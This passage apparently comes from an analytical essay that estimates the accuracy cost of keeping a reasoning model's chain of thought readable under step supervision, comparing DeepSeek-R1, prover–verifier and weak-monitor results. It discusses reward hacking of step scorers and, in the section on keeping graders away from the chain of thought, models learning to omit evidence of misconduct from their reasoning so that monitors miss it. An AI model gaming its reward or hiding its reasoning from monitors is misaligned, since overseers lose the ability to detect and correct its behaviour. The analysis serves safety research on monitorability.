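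Reward hacking could narrow the gap too, because longer training gives a model more opportunities to find text that the scorer overrates. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, about 18 times as many as Palandye and colleagues' models. A method that works for hundreds of steps could fail over thousands, which may partly explain why DeepSeek's experience was less encouraging than the results with small models.

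*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) attributes reward hacking to distortions that step rewards cause in the advantages, and proposes another way to limit it. Its algorithm, TP-GRPO, scores longer passages called thoughts and combines those scores with outcome reward. Text in a correct thought gets the same advantage as it would under outcome reward alone, and the last thought gets no extra reward because the final answer already determines its reward. The title describes the learner as "more efficient", which could mean that it reaches the same accuracy with less training.

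### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Some developers avoid grading the chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader penalises reasoning that reveals misconduct, the model may learn to omit the evidence while continuing to misbehave, and people monitoring its reasoning would then miss the problem.

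OpenAI has not always followed this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes cases in which graders read the chains of thought of recent OpenAI models and affected the models' rewards. OpenAI found these incidents less worrying than the general risk, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness based only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. It rewarded harmlessness based on both the summary and the chain of thought.

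Most forms of step supervision conflict with OpenAI's recommendation, because a learned scorer or judge has to read the steps. Scoring a step by sampling continuations from it and counting the right answers doesn't require a grader to read the step, but it doesn't encourage readable reasoning either. A developer could instead reward the steps in a written solution that follows a private chain of thought. Uesato and Lightman and their colleagues studied models without this separation, in which the steps that people labelled were the solution itself.

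## What size of cost do these numbers imply for step supervision?

Nobody has measured how much accuracy a model loses when a reader has to approve every step of its reasoning. The closest results suggest a loss of between almost nothing and about half of the accuracy that outcome training adds, before counting any benefit from the extra information in step labels. That range comes from problems people can already solve, so it is a poor guide to problems where the best method might be too hard for any reader to follow.

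### The results in common units

A dash in the table means that the developers did not publish the figure needed for the calculation.

| Model and constraint | Accuracy without → with the constraint | Loss in points | Ratio of error rates | Share of gain forgone | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B model, language reward, AIME | – | near 0 | near 1 | – | Little, but one run each |
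| Small Llama model, reward for Ukrainian | 70.9% → 62.5% | 8.4 | 1.3 | 49% | Little, but one run each |
| Sun and colleagues' models, labelled sections, harder competitions | 38.3% → 32.7% (average) | 5.6 | 1.1 | – | Format of the worked examples |
| Kirchner and colleagues' prover, checkable by a small verifier | about 80% → about 60% | 20 | 2.0 | 50% | Stopping rule; half of training spent on wrong answers |
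| Kim and Lee's single prover, same kind of constraint | 57.0% → 22.3% | 34.7 | 1.8 | 73% | Stopped in the fourth round; half of training spent on wrong answers |
| Kim and Lee's solver with a translator | 57.0% → 56.9% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2% | A second model, which saw the solver's answer |
| R1-Zero → R1, CNMO | 88.1% → 78.8% | 9.3 | 1.8 | – | Whole training pipelines |
| R1-Zero → R1, GPQA Diamond | 75.8% → 71.5% | 4.3 | 1.2 | – | Whole training pipelines |

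The last two rows compare whole training pipelines, so neither figure is a legibility tax. Both rows also use tests on which R1 did worse than R1-Zero. On MATH-500, R1 did better, getting 2.7% of problems wrong to R1-Zero's 4.1%, an error ratio of 0.7. Using that test instead could suggest that readable reasoning raises accuracy.

The CNMO result looks as bad as the single prover's by error ratio, although the single prover lost nearly four times as many points. The single prover's baseline already got 43% of problems wrong, so even a prover that solved nothing would have had a ratio of only 2.3. The share of gain forgone is a better measure for models this weak.

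Two of the larger losses come to about half of the gain, but R1's development suggests that rules about language and style can lead to a much smaller loss when a model starts from solutions that another model found freely. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME, so a model that gave up half of that gain would have scored about 47%. Dev2, which came out of reinforcement learning with the language reward, scored 74.0%. The comparison isn't clean, because imitating rewritten versions of R1-Zero's solutions had already brought the model to 59.0%, so part of its skill came from unconstrained training.

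### A language rule as a floor

Under a language rule, the model can try any approach and skip any step, provided it writes in the right language. Step supervision is stricter because a reader has to approve each step. If that reader knows only English, every chain they approve is in English, so the best possible accuracy with their approval can't exceed the best possible under an English-only rule. By this argument, step supervision would reduce accuracy at least as much as the language rule does.

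That floor depends on which languages the judge reads. The Llama model lost 8.4 points by reasoning in Ukrainian, but a developer with English-speaking judges would have no reason to impose that language, so the floor would be close to zero. A judge that reads several languages, as many large models do, might approve a mixed chain that breaks the rule. For a model that already reasons mostly in English or Chinese, the best estimate of the floor is the small coding loss in DeepSeek's ablation, which is too low to rule out many possible values for the accuracy loss from step supervision.

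The argument also concerns the best possible accuracy, while experiments measure the accuracy that training reaches. A stricter rule can produce a better model if its feedback is easier to learn from. Experiments may also underestimate the accuracy lost to a language rule, since the Llama model still wrote about 18% of its words in other languages.

### The prover–verifier figure as an overestimate

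OpenAI's prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier judged, which may have inflated its 20-point loss. Step supervision could have the same effect, depending on which text the developer supervises.

Suppose a model reasons privately, then writes out a solution whose steps judges approve. The model can search for an answer however it likes, so 20 points probably overstates the loss of accuracy. If the judges instead approve the steps of the chain of thought itself, the model is in much the same position as OpenAI's prover, and 20 points is a more relevant estimate. Kirchner and colleagues prefer a separate solution. They warn that any training pressure on the chain of thought may limit accuracy and could also make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

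A step judge could be easier to satisfy than OpenAI's verifier. The prover's reward was relative, so it could penalise even a clear, correct solution. If a step judge approves every correct and easily checked step, its standard is fixed, and a model that meets it earns no extra reward for going further. But a step judge could also be stricter. The verifier scored each solution as a whole and might miss a weak line in an otherwise convincing argument, whereas a step judge would penalise that line.

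### What the labels add

Step labels also give the model information that outcome reward leaves out, such as where a failed solution first went wrong. A comparison between training on approved steps and training on answers alone therefore combines two effects:

change in accuracy = gain from the extra information − loss from keeping the steps readable

In the small-model experiments, step rewards mostly raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points. If the labels add 5 points and the readability requirement subtracts 3, the developer sees a gain of 2 points and may conclude that the requirement did not reduce accuracy. Without it, the same labels would have added all 5 points. If the requirement instead subtracts 8 points, accuracy falls by 3.

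Subtracting the losses in the table from the measured gains would be wrong, because they come from different models and tests. The gains also come from step rewards that did not target readability, and existing step scorers seem largely insensitive to it. Roytburg and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a public process reward model, to score chains of thought from 12 models. Across models and tests, its scores had almost no correlation with how much the chains helped weaker models (+0.02 over all chains and −0.05 over chains for problems that every model had solved).

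Two general reward models trained on preferences between pairs of answers did no better. Their correlations were about −0.3 over all chains and close to zero on the problems every model solved. Training on any of these scores could raise accuracy without making the steps easier to follow. A developer who wants readable steps has to ask for them separately, and the loss of accuracy from requiring readability arises only then.

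### Harder problems

A constraint can lower accuracy more on hard problems, because outcome training raises accuracy most there. *DeepSeek-R1* tracks R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. A constraint that removed half of each gain would lower accuracy by about 8.5 points on level 4 and 17.5 points on level 5.

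A constraint may remove a larger share of the gain too, as it did in the Ukrainian experiment. Unconstrained reasoning also tends to be least legible on hard questions, so more of it must change to meet a readability rule.

DeepSeek's ablation does not fit this pattern. AIME is much harder than grade-school mathematics, yet the language reward had no clear effect on AIME scores. But that model had drifted only a little from the target language, so difficulty may matter mainly when it leads a model to write something the rule forbids.

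### Weaker readers

A model could also lose more accuracy as the gap in ability between it and its reader grows. The broadest evidence on this comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who collected 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. They truncated each chain at every third sentence and asked two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to finish the problem from each cut. A chain's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy across all the cuts, and it is high when even the early steps help.

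The correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility comes from models by different makers. Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between makers. The table gives each model's accuracy and its transfer-utility rank among the 12, where 1 is the most helpful to weaker models.

| Family | More accurate model | Rank | Less accurate model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
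| GPT-OSS | 120B (81%) | 11 | 20B (76%) | 9 |
| Qwen3 | 4B (64%) | 6 | 8B (57%) | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B (53%) | 8 | 12B (49%) | 7 |

The more accurate model ranks lower in all three families, but only by one or two places. In the Qwen3 family, the more accurate model is the smaller one, so size alone can't explain the pattern.

The overall correlation is less certain than the 95% confidence interval that Roytburg and colleagues give, −0.42 to −0.36, suggests. That interval is far too narrow for so few models. Treating the 36 combinations of model and test as independent would give roughly −0.6 to −0.1. Roytburg and colleagues also limited each response to 8,192 tokens, and one model's chains averaged 5,716. The limit may have cut off some models with long chains before they answered, which would lower their accuracy, and long chains tended to be the most helpful to weaker models. Adjusting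 for length barely changed the correlation (−0.37), but that can't recover the answers the models never reached.

A model can be highly accurate and still write chains that weaker models can use. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 tied for third in accuracy at 70%, and they ranked first and third for transfer utility. Both wrote long chains, so they may have kept their reasoning usable by using more tokens rather than by losing accuracy.

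#### Catching a stronger model's mistakes

Step supervision requires a reader to notice errors, which is harder than continuing sound work. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by asking weak monitors whether solutions were right. They scored the monitors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a monitor flags most of the wrong solutions and few of the right ones. The table shows results on competition mathematics for errors planted by another model and for the models' own errors.

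| Model that wrote the solutions | F1, planted errors | F1, own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.832 | 0.470 |

On the models' own errors, the monitors also did worse with GPT-OSS-120B than with the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B (0.630), as we would expect if a widening gap makes supervision harder. But the solutions came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed, and the errors a strong model still makes may be subtler than a weak model's. The drop could reflect mistakes that are harder to spot as well as less helpful writing.

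The subject matters too. On graduate-level science, transfer utility did not predict the monitors' performance once the team adjusted for length, probably because the monitors lacked the facts they needed. On such questions, a developer might give up accuracy to keep reasoning readable and still get unreliable step labels.

#### Evidence from training

Roytburg and colleagues did not train any model to be more readable, so their results show how weak readers fare with existing models, not how much accuracy would be lost by training models to help them. They suggest that the trade-off may simply reflect a lack of training for legibility. OpenAI's prover–verifier experiment is the only one here that varied the gap between model and reader during training. The prover's accuracy followed a similar course with most of the smaller verifiers, but training became unstable with the smallest. It seems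 more likely that a verifier below some minimum size can't do the job than that accuracy falls steadily as the gap widens, although untuned settings may also have contributed to the instability.

Reasoning also does not always become harder to monitor as a model improves. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small models through reinforcement learning and found a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative in mathematics and more strongly positive in programming. But models of this size are still close to their readers in ability, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

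### A tax or a ceiling?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason to expect a different kind of accuracy loss. It argues that when models learn to copy human reasoning, their performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", because copying keeps them from exploring better methods that people don't use. If approving steps had the same effect, models trained to keep their reasoning readable would stop improving at some level, while models trained without that constraint would continue to improve.

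The argument is about imitation, but step supervision only requires a judge to recognise a good step, not to come up with it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, so a limit set by what readers can check should be higher than one set by what they can produce. Supervising one step at a time may raise the limit further, since a reader can approve each line of a very long argument without holding the whole of it in mind.

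DeepSeek's own examples of better reasoning are also easy to read. DeepSeek says human solutions often leave out explicit reflection and verification, and that R1-Zero learned to do both. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. These checks depart from the way people write up solutions, but a reader can easily follow them. DeepSeek does not identify any method that worked for R1-Zero but that people could not understand.

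Such methods may still exist. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the worry with a short, fast sorting program whose purpose is hard to see from its code. But the program uses bitonic sorting, which people invented and can explain. A true ceiling would require a method that nobody could break down into steps a reader could check, or one that needed too many steps to check in practice.

The table shows how a fixed accuracy penalty and an accuracy ceiling would differ as a model improves. It uses an invented test on which 30% of the problems can be solved only by methods that no reader can follow.

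| Accuracy without the constraint | With a fixed tax of 5 points | With a ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 70% | 65% | 70% |
| 90% | 85% | 70% |
| 98% | 93% | 70% |

With the fixed tax, a developer always loses a little accuracy, but a somewhat better model makes up the difference. The ceiling causes no loss until the unconstrained model passes 70%. The loss then grows to 20 and then 28 points, and better models don't reduce it. An experiment at either of the first two stages would make the ceiling look like the smaller problem. The two could also occur together, so finding a tax would not rule out a ceiling.

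Tests that people can solve don't show which of these applies. Each problem on such a test has a solution that a suitably trained person can follow, so the ceiling for that reader is 100%. The last column of the table would then match the first, however good the model became. A constrained model might still fail to find the readable solution, but that loss would be a tax, which better training could reduce.

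The tests in the common-unit table are of this type. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reports that people with PhD-level knowledge and web access scored higher than R1, so R1's 4.3-point deficit probably doesn't come from a shortage of human-readable methods. Codeforces problems also have solutions that people can understand, even though R1 outperformed 96.3% of participants there.

A ceiling could show up on easy problems if the reader were weak enough, and OpenAI's smallest verifier may have been that weak. A ceiling could explain the poor accuracy of the prover trained against it, but so could unstable training.
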